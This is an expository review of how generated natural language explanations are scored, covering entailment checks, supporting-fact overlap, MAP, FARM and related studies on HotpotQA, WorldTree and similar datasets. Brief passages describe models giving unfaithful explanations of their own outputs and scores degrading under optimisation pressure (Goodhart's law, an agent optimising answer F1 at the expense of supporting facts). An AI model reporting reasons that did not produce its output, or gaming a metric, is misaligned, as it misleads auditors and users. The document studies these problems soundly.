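# Evaluating natural language explanations: what entailment and supporting-fact metrics miss

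## What a generated explanation is and what it is scored on

A natural language explanation is ordinary text meant to account for a fact, an answer or a decision. Language models often produce explanations, sometimes because a user asks why and sometimes because a developer trained the model to give its reasoning with its answer. To compare models, researchers have mostly scored their explanations with two kinds of metric. Entailment metrics measure whether the answer follows from the explanation, and supporting-fact metrics measure how many of the facts that human annotators marked as necessary appear in it. Researchers disagree about whether either metric tracks the quality of an explanation.

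WorldTree is a collection of school science questions with explanations that trained annotators put together by hand. One question asks for an example of a force producing heat, and the right answer is two sticks getting warm when rubbed together. Valentino, Thayaparan and Freitas (2020), in *Unification-based Reconstruction of Multi-hop Explanations for Science Questions*, list the five facts in the explanation. Two describe the physics: friction occurs when the surfaces of two objects move against each other, and friction raises an object's temperature. The other three connect the physics to the question: friction is a kind of force, a stick is a kind of object, and rubbing things together means moving one against the other.

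In philosophy of science, the explanandum is the fact or event that needs explaining, and the explanans is the set of statements offered to explain it. Here the explanans is the set of five facts. In *Scientific Explanation and Natural Language*, Valentino and Freitas (2022) present the explanandum as a sentence made by joining the question to its answer: the warming of two rubbed sticks is an example of a force producing heat. In machine learning, a "gold explanation" is one that human annotators wrote or assembled, and that researchers use as the reference when they score a model's attempt.

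What belongs in an explanation depends on how the thing to be explained is worded. A child who asks why the sticks get warm wants the two friction facts. The line about friction being a force is there only because the exam question was about forces. So even in this simple case, the gold explanation both accounts for the warmth and shows that the exam answer is correct.

The annotators' procedure also affects what an explanation contains. In *WorldTree*, Jansen, Wainwright and colleagues (2018) required every sentence of an explanation to share words with the question, the answer or another sentence, which is why one line gives the meaning of "rub together". They call such lines lexical glue and admit that the category is artificial. They also had to decide how much detail to include, and aimed somewhere between the level of a young child and first principles. To understand why thick bark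 helps a tree survive a forest fire, a teacher may need to hear only that bark is a protective covering, while a five-year-old also needs to hear that fire harms trees. Another team could have included less detail and still explained the answer correctly, and Jansen and colleagues say that one question can have many correct explanations.

### Three things that go by one name

Researchers use "explanation" to mean an account of why a fact holds, a justification for believing an answer, or a model's report of why it gave an output. A score that works for one of these may be useless for another.

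An account of why a fact holds describes the world. "Friction heats the sticks" is a good account if friction does heat the sticks, whether or not anyone has ever doubted that they get warm.

A justification gives evidence that an answer is correct. *HOTPOTQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) gives an example about the rock group Mother Love Bone, one of whose members died just before the release of its album "Apple". The question is what that member's former band was. The answer is Malfunkshun, and the supporting sentences, taken from two Wikipedia paragraphs, identify the man as Andrew Wood and connect him with both bands. These sentences give a reader good reason to accept the answer. They do not explain why Wood joined Malfunkshun, which was not part of the question.

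WorldTree also contains explanations that justify an answer without accounting for why it is true. *WorldTree V2* (Xie, Thiem and colleagues, 2020), which made the collection about three times as large, includes a question about petrified palm trees in rock near glaciers. The correct answer is that the area once had a tropical climate. According to the gold explanation, petrified plants are fossils, a fossil shows that the plant used to live where it lies, and palms usually live in the tropics. These facts are a good reason to believe the answer, but they don't explain why the climate was tropical. The dependence in nature runs the other way, since the warm climate let the palms grow. The annotators followed their instructions, which were to describe the reasoning that leads to the correct answer.

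A model's report of why it gave an output is a claim about the model, and it is correct if it describes what actually produced the output. Suppose a model picks the sticks because "warm" and "heat" often occur together in its training text, and then prints the five facts about friction. The report would be false even though the physics is right. Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021), in *Teach Me to Explain*, a review of 65 datasets of explanations, describe this difference using the terms plausibility and faithfulness. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation seems to a reader, whether or not it is true. Faithfulness is how well an explanation reports what actually produced the model's output. They observe that for the simplest kind of explanation, a set of highlighted words in the input, researchers use human annotations to measure only plausibility. Such annotations cannot measure faithfulness,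 because an annotator who has never examined the model cannot have recorded what happened inside it.

### What the common datasets contain

Five datasets come up repeatedly in this work. The sizes given for e-SNLI and QASC are those that Wiegreffe and Marasović list.

| Dataset | What the annotators supplied | What the annotation supports |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | The Wikipedia sentences that determine the answer to a factual question; 112,779 examples | Believing the answer |
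| e-SNLI | Free text on why a pair of statements has its label; about 569,000 pairs | Accepting the label |
| WorldTree | About six facts per school science question, from a shared store; 5,114 questions in the second version | Believing the answer, and often also an account of why the fact holds |
| QASC | Two science facts that combine to answer a multiple-choice question; 9,980 questions | The same mixture, in shorter form |
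| EntailmentBank | A tree of facts that leads by intermediate conclusions to the answer | Deriving the answer step by step |

*METGEN* (2022), which presents a system for building such trees, includes an example in which a student stirs hot chocolate with a spoon. The system has to derive the statement that heat passes from the chocolate to the spoon by conduction. The candidate facts include that metal conducts heat and that spoons are usually made of metal. They also include both friction sentences from the sticks example, which don't help explain conduction. A fact that is central to one explanation can thus be irrelevant to another, so a grader has to judge each fact against the statement it is supposed to explain.

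People wrote or chose every reference explanation in the five datasets to support a correct answer, so none is a model's report on itself. HotpotQA's explanations are almost all justifications, while the science datasets mix justifications with accounts of why things happen. The tutorial *Reasoning with Natural Language Explanations* (Valentino and Freitas, 2024) instead distinguishes extractive tasks from abstractive ones. In extractive tasks, for which its example is HotpotQA, the text given to the model already contains everything the explanation needs, while in abstractive tasks the explanation has to bring in definitions and general relations from elsewhere. The sticks question is abstractive because it never mentions friction, so a model that explains the answer has to supply the general fact.

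Yang and colleagues proposed testing how explainable a model is by comparing the sentences it selects with the ones crowd workers marked. This kind of score measures supporting-fact overlap, or how closely the facts in an explanation match those annotators marked as necessary. It is a reference-based metric, meaning it requires a gold explanation for comparison.

### Entailment

The other common score is based on entailment, an idea from logic. A set of statements entails another statement if that statement cannot be false while all the statements in the set are true. For example, "every stick in this pile is oak" and "this stick is in the pile" together entail "this stick is oak". Recognizing this requires no knowledge of trees. The entailment also holds when the starting statements are false. If half the pile is pine, the two statements still entail that the stick is oak, but that conclusion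 may well be false.

Natural language inference, or NLI, is the task of judging this relation between ordinary sentences. A system receives a premise and a hypothesis and labels the pair "entailment" if the premise makes the hypothesis true, "contradiction" if the premise rules it out, and "neutral" if it does neither. Wiegreffe and Marasović reproduce some pairs from e-SNLI. In one, the premise describes a white race dog running on a track, the hypothesis describes it running around its yard, and the label is contradiction. In another, the premise describes a shirtless man in white shorts, and the hypothesis describes a man in white shorts running on the sidewalk. That pair is neutral because the premise leaves open what the man is doing. The first premise would entail "A dog is running."

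Entailment in NLI is a looser standard than logical entailment. It means roughly what a sensible reader would conclude using everyday knowledge. For example, the human explanation for the dog pair is that a race track "is not usually in someone's yard". The word "usually" allows for exceptions, and both sentences would be true if the owner had a track behind the house.

To score an explanation this way, researchers use the explanation as the premise and restate the answer as a full sentence, which becomes the hypothesis. A trained classifier, a logic solver or a person then judges whether the answer follows from the explanation, which is called an entailment check. The argument for the sticks is that sticks are objects, and rubbing them together moves their surfaces against each other, so friction occurs. Friction raises the temperature of objects, so the sticks get warmer. Friction is a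 force, so a force has produced the heat. *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models* (2022) contains a proof with nearly the same structure, about a student who rubs his cold hands on a winter day. It uses the same two friction facts and concludes in two steps that the temperature of the hands will increase.

A strict logic solver would be unable to complete the sticks argument near its end, because the five facts are about temperature, the statement to be explained is about heat, and none of the facts links the two terms. Most human readers fill that gap without noticing it. The same gold explanation could therefore pass an entailment check when a person judges it and fail when a solver does.

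### The claim against the usual scores

Valentino and Freitas observe that most evaluations of explanations look at entailment or supporting facts. They argue that deduction and entailment are not enough, because they do not distinguish an argument that explains from one that only predicts. For example, "Sticks always get warm when someone rubs them together, and someone is rubbing these two" entails, correctly, that these two sticks will get warm, but it doesn't explain why, because it leaves out friction. In their view, the main function of an explanation is unification, which means showing that apparently unrelated phenomena fit a common pattern. Friction, for instance, explains why both sticks and hands get warm when rubbed. They want evaluators to test whether a system can perform abstraction (moving from sticks to objects in general), identify unifying causal mechanisms, and interpret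 regularities, which are general statements that cover many cases. They do not give a procedure for testing these abilities.

The preprint dates from 2022, and *Philosophy & Technology* published a revised version, *On the Nature of Explanation*, in 2024. The revision keeps the objection to entailment but softens the claim that an explanation must cite causes and mechanisms. According to the journal abstract, an explanation "typically cites" them.

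That objection still leaves room for entailment as one test among several, because Valentino and Freitas regard predictive power as necessary for an adequate explanation, though not sufficient. Their reason applies to entailment but not to supporting-fact overlap. If a gold explanation really explains, so does any explanation that matches it completely, so a critic of overlap scores has to find fault with partial matches or with the gold explanations themselves. Valentino and Freitas are also writing about scientific explanation. Someone who asks for the name of Andrew Wood's former band wants good grounds for the answer, and it is hard to see what unification would add.

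The dispute matters in practice because people use these scores to make decisions. Wiegreffe and Marasović list three uses for human explanations: as extra data to improve a model's predictions, as examples from which a model learns to explain, and as the ground truth for evaluating the explanations it generates. A school that picks an AI science tutor by its entailment score could choose one that tells pupils sticks always get warm when rubbed, because that sentence supports the prediction as strongly as the account of friction does.

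The choice of score matters more when a model is trained on it, because training pushes the model toward whatever scores well. The 2024 tutorial by Valentino and Freitas covers systems that pair a language model with a theorem prover, a program that checks formal proofs, to verify and refine the logic of an explanation. If refinement stops as soon as the answer follows from the explanation, the bare generalisation about sticks meets that condition as well as the friction facts do, and it is shorter.

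An auditor who wants to know why a model turned down a loan application needs an explanation that accurately describes what happened inside the model. Neither overlap with a human explanation nor entailment of the decision measures this, and a high score on either could make a false explanation seem credible.

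## Scoring by overlap with annotated supporting facts

To calculate supporting-fact overlap, researchers treat each explanation as a set of sentences. Precision is the share of the system's sentences that belong to the gold set. Recall is the share of the gold sentences that the system returned. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low.

- precision = gold facts returned ÷ all facts returned
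- recall = gold facts returned ÷ all gold facts
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

HotpotQA also scores the answer in this way, using words instead of sentences. If the gold answer is "Malfunkshun" and a system answers "the band Malfunkshun", the scoring program drops the article and finds that one of the two remaining words matches. Answer precision is 0.5 and answer recall is 1. To rank systems on both tasks at once, Yang and colleagues defined a joint score for each question, which they then average over all questions:

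- joint precision = answer precision × supporting-fact precision
- joint recall = answer recall × supporting-fact recall
- joint F1 = 2 × joint precision × joint recall ÷ (joint precision + joint recall)

Schuff, Adel and Vu (2020), in *F1 is Not Enough! Models and Evaluation Towards User-Centered Explainable Question Answering*, show how a system can get an F1 of 0.5 for an unhelpful explanation. The question asks for the area of the desert that the town of Ghanzi is in the middle of, and the system correctly answers 900,000 km². One gold fact places Ghanzi in the middle of the Kalahari Desert, and the other gives the Kalahari's area. The system returns the first fact and an irrelevant sentence about the size of Ghanzi. One of its two sentences is gold, and it finds one of the two gold facts, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.5. Joint F1 is also 0.5 because the answer is perfect. But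 the explanation never mentions the desert's area, so a reader can't use it to check the answer.

F1 gives every gold fact the same weight. If the system had returned the sentence with the area instead of the one about Ghanzi's location, it would still have scored 0.5, even though the reader could have found the number. Deleting the irrelevant sentence from its actual output would have raised the score to 0.67, even though the area would still be missing.

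Joint F1 can also be too harsh. Suppose a system gives the area of the wrong desert and cites the sentence it took the number from. Joint F1 is zero, although the citation would help a reader catch the mistake. Schuff and colleagues argue that such an explanation deserves some credit. That seems right if the explanation is meant to report how the system reached its output, but not if it is meant to justify the answer, because a false answer can't be justified.

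People don't reach a perfect score either. Yang and colleagues had at least three more crowd workers annotate each of 1,000 examples, then compared the original worker's annotation with the new one that matched it best. Joint F1 was 82.6 out of 100. The two annotations had the same answer and exactly the same supporting sentences in only 52.3% of cases. Workers agreed less about the supporting facts than about the answers, and Yang and colleagues suggest this may be because choosing the facts is more subjective.

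### Ranking facts from a bank

Explanations in WorldTree come from a shared bank of facts, so systems can be tested on how they rank those facts. *TextGraphs 2019 Shared Task on Multi-Hop Inference for Explanation Regeneration* (Jansen and Ustalov, 2019) describes a competition in which a system received a question with its correct answer and had to sort about 4,950 facts so that those in the gold explanation came first. The organisers scored the lists by mean average precision (MAP).

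To calculate average precision for one question, go down the list and stop at each gold fact. At each stop, work out what share of the facts so far are gold, and then average these shares over all the gold facts. If there are n gold facts, at ranks r₁, r₂ and so on down to rₙ, then

average precision = (1/r₁ + 2/r₂ + … + n/rₙ) ÷ n

MAP is the mean of this value over all questions. The measure comes from search engine research, and *Efficient and Effective Tree-based and Neural Learning to Rank* (2023) gives an equivalent formula for documents.

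One of the competition's questions asks which process turns an ice cube into water when a student leaves it on a plate in the sun. The answer is melting, and the gold explanation has eleven facts. A simple word-matching program ranked them 1, 7, 18, 53, 102, 384, 408, 858, 860, 3,778 and 3,956. The precisions at those ranks (1/1, 2/7, 3/18 and so on) add up to about 1.63, and dividing by eleven gives an average precision of 0.149. More than 60% of that total comes from the first-ranked fact, which is only that melting is a kind of process. Every fact about the sun warming the ice ranked 53rd or lower. The program's fourth-ranked statement was that melting happens when solids are heated above their melting point. A teacher might use it, but it counted as an error because the annotators had chosen a different sentence about melting.

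The best system in 2019 reached a MAP of 0.56. Later papers also used MAP, including *Hybrid Autoregressive Inference for Scalable Multi-hop Explanation Regeneration* (2021), which tested its system on 1,240 questions. However, a ranking isn't an explanation, because it has no cutoff. A reader needs perhaps six facts, but gold facts ranked hundreds of places further down still raise the MAP score.

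For the 2021 competition, Thayaparan, Valentino and colleagues (2021), in *TextGraphs 2021 Shared Task on Multi-Hop Inference for Explanation Regeneration*, replaced MAP with a measure that uses degrees of relevance. Annotators rated facts from 0 to 6, and a system scored higher for putting highly rated facts near the top. The winner scored 0.82 out of a possible 1, but 0.467 on facts that shared no words with the question or answer. Those facts can matter most in an explanation, like the friction facts in the sticks example.

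### Order, direction and connection

F1 treats an explanation as a set of sentences, so shuffling them leaves the score unchanged. MAP depends on whether gold facts come before other facts, but swapping two gold facts doesn't change it. *Ranking Facts for Explaining Answers to Elementary Science Questions* (2021) therefore added a stricter test to MAP, in which a fact counts as correct only if it occupies exactly the same position as in the gold explanation. This test is too strict about order. An explanation of the warm sticks can reasonably begin or end with the statement that friction is a force, but the test accepts only one of these.

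Overlap scores also miss some differences in the direction of dependence. A system could use the same facts about petrified palms to argue that the area once had a tropical climate or that the palms made the climate tropical. The second argument is wrong, but both receive full marks if the score only checks which sentences are present. Overlap scores can more easily detect a reversal within a single fact, because "friction raises temperature" and "temperature raises friction" would be separate entries in a fact bank, and only one would be gold.

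A further problem is that a system can find all the right facts without connecting them. *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) calls this disconnected reasoning. In the paper's example, a system is meant to find the year the Cold War started, 1947 according to the text, and then the country that became independent that year, India. But only one sentence in the text mentions the Cold War, and only one gives a date for a country's independence. A system can therefore pick out each sentence separately, without comparing the years, and still get a perfect score for both its answer and its supporting facts.

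To measure how often this could happen, Trivedi and colleagues built a test that works with any model:

1. Remove one of the two supporting paragraphs, ask the question, and record the model's answer and the facts it selects.
2. Put that paragraph back, remove the other one, and ask again.
3. Merge the two sets of facts, and keep whichever answer the model gave with more confidence.

If the merged output is correct, the model could have earned its score without processing both paragraphs together. For questions with more than two supporting facts, the test tries every way of splitting them into two groups and uses the split on which the model does best.

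They applied the test to XLNet, a strong language model at the time. It had an answer F1 of 71.9 on HotpotQA, but according to the test, only 17.5 of those points came from reasoning that connected the facts. XLNet's joint score for answers and supporting paragraphs was 14 points higher than the original 2018 baseline's, but the part from connected reasoning was only 3 points higher. When they trained XLNet on the divided texts, it reached an F1 of 91.2 for finding the supporting paragraphs and 75.7 for finding the supporting sentences. As a check, they ran a model that could read only one paragraph at a time. Its scores on the divided texts and the ordinary questions were nearly identical, as expected, because it could not connect facts from different paragraphs.

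Their remedy was to add copies of each question with a supporting paragraph missing. The model has to recognise that these copies can't be answered, and a mistake on any copy reduces its score for the question to zero. This change lowered the highest answer score that XLNet could reach by disconnected reasoning from 59.8 to 40.7.

Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge that the test unfairly penalises a model that has already learned one of the missing facts. This matters more now than it did in 2020. A current language model has learned from its training when India became independent, so it could answer correctly with either paragraph removed, and the test would count this as disconnected reasoning. Disconnected reasoning also may not affect the reader, since someone given both sentences about 1947 can connect them whether or not the model did. It is therefore a strong objection to treating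 overlap as evidence of how a model reasons, but a weaker objection to using overlap to check whether a justification contains what a reader needs.

### Good explanations that use other facts

Because one question can have many correct explanations, a system can also lose marks for a good one. Jansen, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On the Challenges of Evaluating Compositional Explanations in Multi-Hop Inference*, give the example of a question about what is likely to happen when people clear trees from land. The answer is soil erosion. The gold explanation is that trees are plants, plants have roots, roots inhibit erosion, and removing an inhibitor lets a process happen. One model's explanation was that wind and water move soil, tree roots reduce this, and erosion increases with deforestation. The two explanations share no facts, so the model's overlap score is zero, although its explanation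 is arguably easier to follow.

To find out how common this is, they recruited three raters with 8 to 20 years of science teaching experience. For each question, two language models selected the facts most likely to be useful, and two of the raters scored each fact from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (core). This produced ratings for about 126,000 facts. The raters considered 98.5% of the gold facts relevant, so the original annotators had chosen well. But they also found about 80,600 relevant facts outside the gold explanations, about 18 per question. The work was hard even for experienced teachers, and two raters gave the same score only 61% of the time, though most of their disagreements were by a single point.

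Using these ratings changed which system scored higher. Against the original gold facts, the rankers RoBERTa and TFR-BERT had MAP scores of 0.57 and 0.49. When every fact the teachers rated important or core counted as gold, RoBERTa scored 0.61 and TFR-BERT 0.63. Some of TFR-BERT's gain is unsurprising because, unlike RoBERTa, it was trained on the teachers' ratings. Even so, the result shows that a comparison between systems can depend on which acceptable facts the annotators happened to write down.

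Jansen and colleagues then tested whole explanations, each about eight facts long, on 50 questions. They measured relevance, which is the share of facts that bear on the question, and completeness, which is whether the facts together lead from the question to the answer without a significant gap. To count as complete in the automatic version, an explanation had to include every gold fact that the teachers had rated important or core. For the manual version, an expert read the explanation and judged whether anything was missing. The three systems were a text generator, a ranker that returned its top eight facts, and a program that filled in templates known as schemas.

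| System | Relevance, automatic | Relevance, manual | Completeness, automatic | Completeness, manual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text generator (T5) | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.10 | 0.44 |
| Ranker (TFR-BERT) | 0.72 | 0.93 | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| Schemas | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.21 | 0.44 |

Automatic scoring underestimated completeness by at least a factor of two for every system, and by more than a factor of four for the text generator. It also made the schema program look twice as good as the generator, although the two were equal in the manual judgements. The automatic scores already used the teachers' ratings, so adding expert knowledge about individual facts hadn't closed the gap.

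Completeness depends on the combination of facts, and a program can't determine from ratings of individual facts which combinations are enough. Collecting several gold explanations per question helps when explanations are short. Jansen and colleagues mention one dataset with three explanations per question and another in which crowd workers judged ten candidate pairs of facts for each question and accepted 26% of the pairs. When explanations have six or more facts, there are too many workable combinations to list.

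The manual study was small, and the first judgements came from one of the paper's authors, who knew the field but had a stake in the result. A science teacher who checked them agreed on completeness 89% of the time. Errors in the judgements seem unlikely to fully account for a factor of two. The study can't show whether the explanations give the reason a fact holds, since "complete" here means that the reasoning reaches the answer. It also doesn't establish whether the gold explanations are logically valid.

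The Ghanzi example and these results show why overlap scores are difficult to correct. The scores can be too high for an explanation that lacks the crucial fact and too low for a good explanation that uses different facts, and the size of the error varies from system to system.

### Whether higher scores help readers

Schuff and colleagues (2020) tested whether people benefit from systems with higher F1. They compared a standard HotpotQA system with two modified versions. One, Select & Forget, first chose its supporting facts and then answered using only those facts. The other was trained with an extra penalty for mismatches between answers and explanations. A fourth condition showed people the gold answers and gold facts.

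Forty participants each worked in only one of the four conditions. Everyone saw the same 25 questions in random order and judged whether the answer shown was correct. The researchers discarded responses that took less than 15 seconds or more than five minutes, and those from people who already knew the answer. This task differs from simulatability tests, in which people predict the system's output.

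The study also introduced two scores that need no gold explanation. The fact-removal score, FARM, checks whether the system depends on the facts it cites. The researchers remove up to k of the cited facts, run the system again, and record the share of answers that change, c_rel(k). They do the same with facts that the system did not cite, which gives c_irr(k). Then

FARM(k) = c_rel(k) ÷ (1 + c_irr(k))

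A good explanation should score close to 1, because removing the facts it cites changes the answer and removing others does not. For the standard system with k = 4, removing cited facts changed 77.1% of answers and removing other facts changed 16.4%, so FARM was 0.771 ÷ 1.164, or 0.66.

The answer-location score, LocA, checks whether the answer appears in the explanation. If A is the number of answers, I the number located inside the cited facts, and O the number located outside them, then

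LocA = I ÷ (A + O)

In the Ghanzi example, the answer is outside the explanation, so the example adds one to O and nothing to I. LocA would detect that failure. But LocA alone is easy to satisfy, since a system that cites the entire text will always have its answer inside the explanation.

The table gives the results for the three systems. The last two columns show changes from the standard system.

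| System | Joint F1 | FARM(4) | LocA | Correct judgements by users | Wrong answers that users accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 52.5 | 66.2 | 60.5 | – | – |
| Select & Forget | 50.7 | 75.5 | 70.6 | +9.17% | −9.25% |
| Extra penalty | 49.7 | 73.3 | 67.9 | +10.79% | −6.43% |

The system with the highest joint F1 gave the answers that people judged worst. Each F1 variant, whether for answers, supporting facts or both, had at least one undesirable relation to user behaviour, meaning that picking the higher-scoring system would have served people worse in some respect. FARM and LocA had no such relation.

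Results from the system with the extra penalty suggest one reason. Its answers were about as accurate as the standard system's. It found more of the gold facts, raising recall from 85.3 to 93.3, but it also cited more irrelevant ones, which lowered precision from 78.0 to 66.8. F1 penalizes missing and unnecessary facts similarly, but a missing fact may be much worse for someone trying to check an answer.

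These comparisons rest on the ranking of three systems. Three systems have only six possible orders, so two unrelated measures will give the same ranking one time in six and opposite rankings one time in six. The study compared each score with ten measures of user behaviour, so a few undesirable relations would be likely by chance. The comparison also somewhat favoured the new scores, because the researchers had chosen the settings for the extra penalty by checking how often answers fell inside the cited facts, which is the main component of LocA.

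A larger follow-up, *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (Schuff, Adel and colleagues, 2022), studied ten systems from the HotpotQA leaderboard and five artificial ones, such as a system that gave correct answers with random facts. Seventy-five crowd workers each rated 25 outputs from one system. Most correlations between automatic scores and human ratings were below 0.5. Joint F1 had a moderate positive correlation with ratings of how well the explanation showed where the answer came from. The earlier impression that joint F1 might be negatively correlated with human ratings therefore did not hold in general, but the score was still a poor guide to what people thought of an explanation.

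The follow-up also found that answer scores correlated with people's judgements of whether answers were correct, while no explanation score corresponded similarly to a particular human rating. The relation between joint F1 and the ratings weakened over time, and some correlations were negative for later submissions. Schuff and colleagues interpret this as a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less useful once people aim for it. That is plausible for a leaderboard that ranks entries by joint F1, but ten real systems over several years are weak evidence for a trend.

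### Overlap scores in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use these scores, now often to evaluate large language models and the agents built from them. *Bactrainus* (2025) applies the official HotpotQA formulas to language models. *ML-AutoResearch* (2026) generates practice tasks for AI research agents, including one in which an agent must build a HotpotQA system and report joint F1 as the main result. This makes the score a target for the agent, the kind of pressure Goodhart's law describes.

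*Compiled Memory* (2026) tests a method for improving an agent's instructions, using GPT-4o on HotpotQA. An early version learned only from lessons about reaching the answer, and its answer F1 rose while its supporting-fact F1 fell. Without a separate score for supporting facts, this decline could have gone unnoticed. The next version's prompt included the warning "Improving the answer while degrading supporting fact selection is NOT a net win."

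The same work describes joint F1 as answer F1 multiplied by supporting-fact F1, which isn't the official formula. For a system with answer precision of 0.5 and recall of 1, and supporting-fact precision of 1 and recall of 0.5, the official joint F1 is 0.5, while multiplying the two F1 scores gives 0.44. Results calculated in the two ways are not directly comparable.

Some recent work is more careful about what overlap means. Banerjee, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Interpretation*, asked two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B, to label a text, quote the words that supported the label, and write a short explanation. They measured how far the quoted words matched those that people had marked:

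span agreement = 2 × words in both ÷ (words the model quoted + words people marked)

This score is a word-level F1, which the paper calls "span agreement" rather than plausibility because shared words don't establish how good an explanation seems to a reader. The researchers also asked people how convincing the explanations were, and these ratings had a correlation of 0.67 with span agreement. They consider this high enough to use span agreement as a rough substitute for plausibility, though the two can clearly differ.

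They also masked the quoted words to test whether the model's label depended on them. Comprehensiveness is the share of cases in which the label changed, and it plays much the same role as the first half of FARM. The experiment compared explanations in the language of the text (Chinese, Hindi, Arabic or Bengali) with English explanations of the same text. Switching to English lowered comprehensiveness in all 24 combinations of task, language and model, but raised span agreement in 16. For Qwen on e-SNLI in Hindi, span agreement rose from 0.417 to 0.467 while comprehensiveness fell from 0.719 to 0.461. The models labelled the texts almost as accurately after the switch, so poorer understanding of the input doesn't explain the drop in comprehensiveness.

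Two cases show how little the overlap score reveals about whether the quoted words affect the model's label. Given an Arabic text about Egypt, Qwen quoted only the words saying that its capital is Cairo. People had marked a longer passage, so span agreement was just 0.33, but masking the quoted words changed the label. In a Hindi example, the model had to decide whether a woman used an umbrella because of the rain. When explaining in English, it quoted only "it was raining". Span agreement was higher, at 0.50, but masking those words did not change the label.

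## Scoring by entailment

An entailment check does not need a gold explanation, so it can't penalise a good explanation for using different facts. It tests whether the facts lead to the answer when taken together, which Jansen and colleagues needed an expert to judge. In the usual notation, p is the background that comes with a question, E is the set of facts in the explanation, and h is the answer as a full sentence. The explanation passes if

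p ∪ E ⊨ h

The symbol ∪ pools the two sets of statements, and ⊨ means "entails".

Researchers have used classifiers, human experts and theorem provers to judge whether an explanation entails its conclusion, and these methods often disagree. Much of the disagreement comes from how they handle knowledge that the explanation leaves out. A classifier fills in missing facts without reporting them, an expert decides which omissions are acceptable, and a theorem prover fails if any premise the proof needs is missing.

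### Classifiers and language models as judges

The check that takes the fewest resources uses an NLI classifier trained on human-labelled sentence pairs. Given the explanation and the answer, the classifier returns a probability for each of the three labels, and researchers use the probability of entailment as the score.

*How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* (2026) uses a variant that does need a reference. It compares a generated explanation, e, with an approved statement of the meaning it should convey, r:

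validity score = the larger of P(e entails r) and P(r entails e)

Taking the larger value makes the score lenient. If the approved statement is "Friction warms sticks when someone rubs them together" and a model writes "Something warms sticks when someone rubs them together", the model should score well despite leaving out friction, because the approved statement entails the vaguer one. The researchers meant the score to test whether the two texts are compatible, not whether they are equivalent, so the name "logical validity" overstates what it measures.

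Classifiers learn from people's everyday judgements, so their scores reflect everyday knowledge as well as the stated facts. A classifier would probably accept the sticks argument despite the missing link between temperature and heat. This is useful for predicting whether a reader would be satisfied, but the output is a single number, which doesn't show what unstated knowledge the score depends on. A probability of 0.9 also reflects confidence in a label, not how strongly the facts support the answer.

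Researchers can also ask a language model directly whether an argument is valid, but a believable conclusion can mislead it. For example, one might argue that all roses need water and all flowers need water, so all roses are flowers. The conclusion is true but doesn't follow, since the same reasoning would prove that all roses are cats, which also need water. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) tested ten models and found that believability biased all of them when they answered immediately. Under that condition, models from the Qwen-3 and Gemma-3 families were right about 81% to 91% of the time. When the models reasoned step by step first, all ten were right more than 89% of the time, and several exceeded 97%. The bias is therefore a serious problem mainly when models answer without reasoning first.

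### Checking a chain step by step

EntailmentBank's trees split a long argument into short steps. In the sticks example, one step would derive that friction occurs, and the next that the sticks get warmer. Researchers usually score a system's tree by checking whether it uses the same facts as the annotators' tree, joins them in the same way and reaches similar intermediate conclusions. This is another overlap score, and it can penalise a sound argument that takes a different route. A stepwise entailment check instead tests whether each conclusion follows from the statements just before it.

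Dalal, Valentino and colleagues (2024), in *Inference to the Best Explanation in Large Language Models*, include a check of this kind in their evaluation method, IBE-Eval. They have a language model write its explanation as a series of if-then statements, such as "if a balloon is pricked, then the balloon may deflate". A classifier receives the "if" part as the premise and the "then" part as the hypothesis. For each step, and then for the whole explanation,

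step score = P(entailment) − P(contradiction)

explanation score = sum of the step scores ÷ number of steps

An argument fails if any necessary step fails, but averaging the step scores can hide the failure. Four steps that score 0.9 and one that scores 0.1 average 0.74. Dalal and colleagues acknowledge this problem and note that it is worse for longer explanations. Reporting the lowest step score would avoid the problem, but a single classifier mistake would then decide the result.

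Sensible steps can also get low scores. *PEIRCE* (Quan, Valentino and colleagues, 2025), which presents a software framework for generating and checking explanations, gives the example of a cat chasing a bird. GPT-4o explained that the bird would fly away because it would see a threat, try to escape and leave the area. These steps scored only 0.25 on average, on a scale from −1 to 1. A much stranger explanation of why the bird would catch a worm scored 0.09. The better explanation scored higher, but neither score was close to 1. A likely reason is that these steps describe what may happen, while entailment requires near certainty. The score may therefore be more useful for comparing two explanations than for deciding whether either is good enough.

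### Experts translating explanations into logic

The most careful check relies on people. Valentino, Pratt-Hartman and Freitas (2021), in *Do Natural Language Explanations Represent Valid Logical Arguments?*, developed a procedure called Explanation Entailment Verification and applied it to human-written explanations from WorldTree, QASC and e-SNLI. It has three steps:

1. Turn the problem into an argument. The background and the explanation become the premises, and the question with its correct answer filled in becomes the conclusion.
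2. Translate the premises and the conclusion into logical formulas.
3. Decide whether the premises entail the conclusion, and put the explanation in one of five classes.

The classes, with examples from the study, are:

- **Valid and non-redundant.** The conclusion follows, and the argument needs every premise. A woman is playing the violin, and a violin is an instrument, so a woman is playing an instrument.
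- **Valid, but with redundant premises.** The conclusion follows, but some premises do no work. To explain why four people bandaging a head wound are bandaging an injured head, one annotator wrote that people are bandaging an injured head wound.
- **Missing a plausible premise.** The conclusion doesn't follow, but would if someone added a reasonable statement.
- **Logical error.** The argument confuses "some" with "all" or "and" with "or", or it reverses an if-then statement.
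- **No discernible argument.** The conclusion doesn't follow, and there is no obvious repair or simple error. One QASC explanation argues that plants require animals for reproduction because they require seed dispersal and animals probably disperse the seeds.

The results were as follows, in percent. The last row adds the explanations that lack only a plausible premise to the valid ones.

| Class | e-SNLI | QASC | WorldTree | Average |
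|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, every premise needed | 31.37 | 17.65 | 12.24 | 20.42 |
| Valid, some premises redundant | 31.37 | 7.84 | 26.53 | 21.91 |
| Plausible premise missing | 17.65 | 21.57 | 38.78 | 26.00 |
| Logical error | 9.80 | 17.65 | 6.12 | 11.19 |
| No discernible argument | 9.80 | 35.29 | 16.33 | 20.47 |
| **All valid** | 62.74 | 25.49 | 38.77 | 42.33 |
| **All invalid** | 37.25 | 74.51 | 61.23 | 57.66 |
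| Valid, or missing only a plausible premise | 80.39 | 47.06 | 77.55 | 68.33 |

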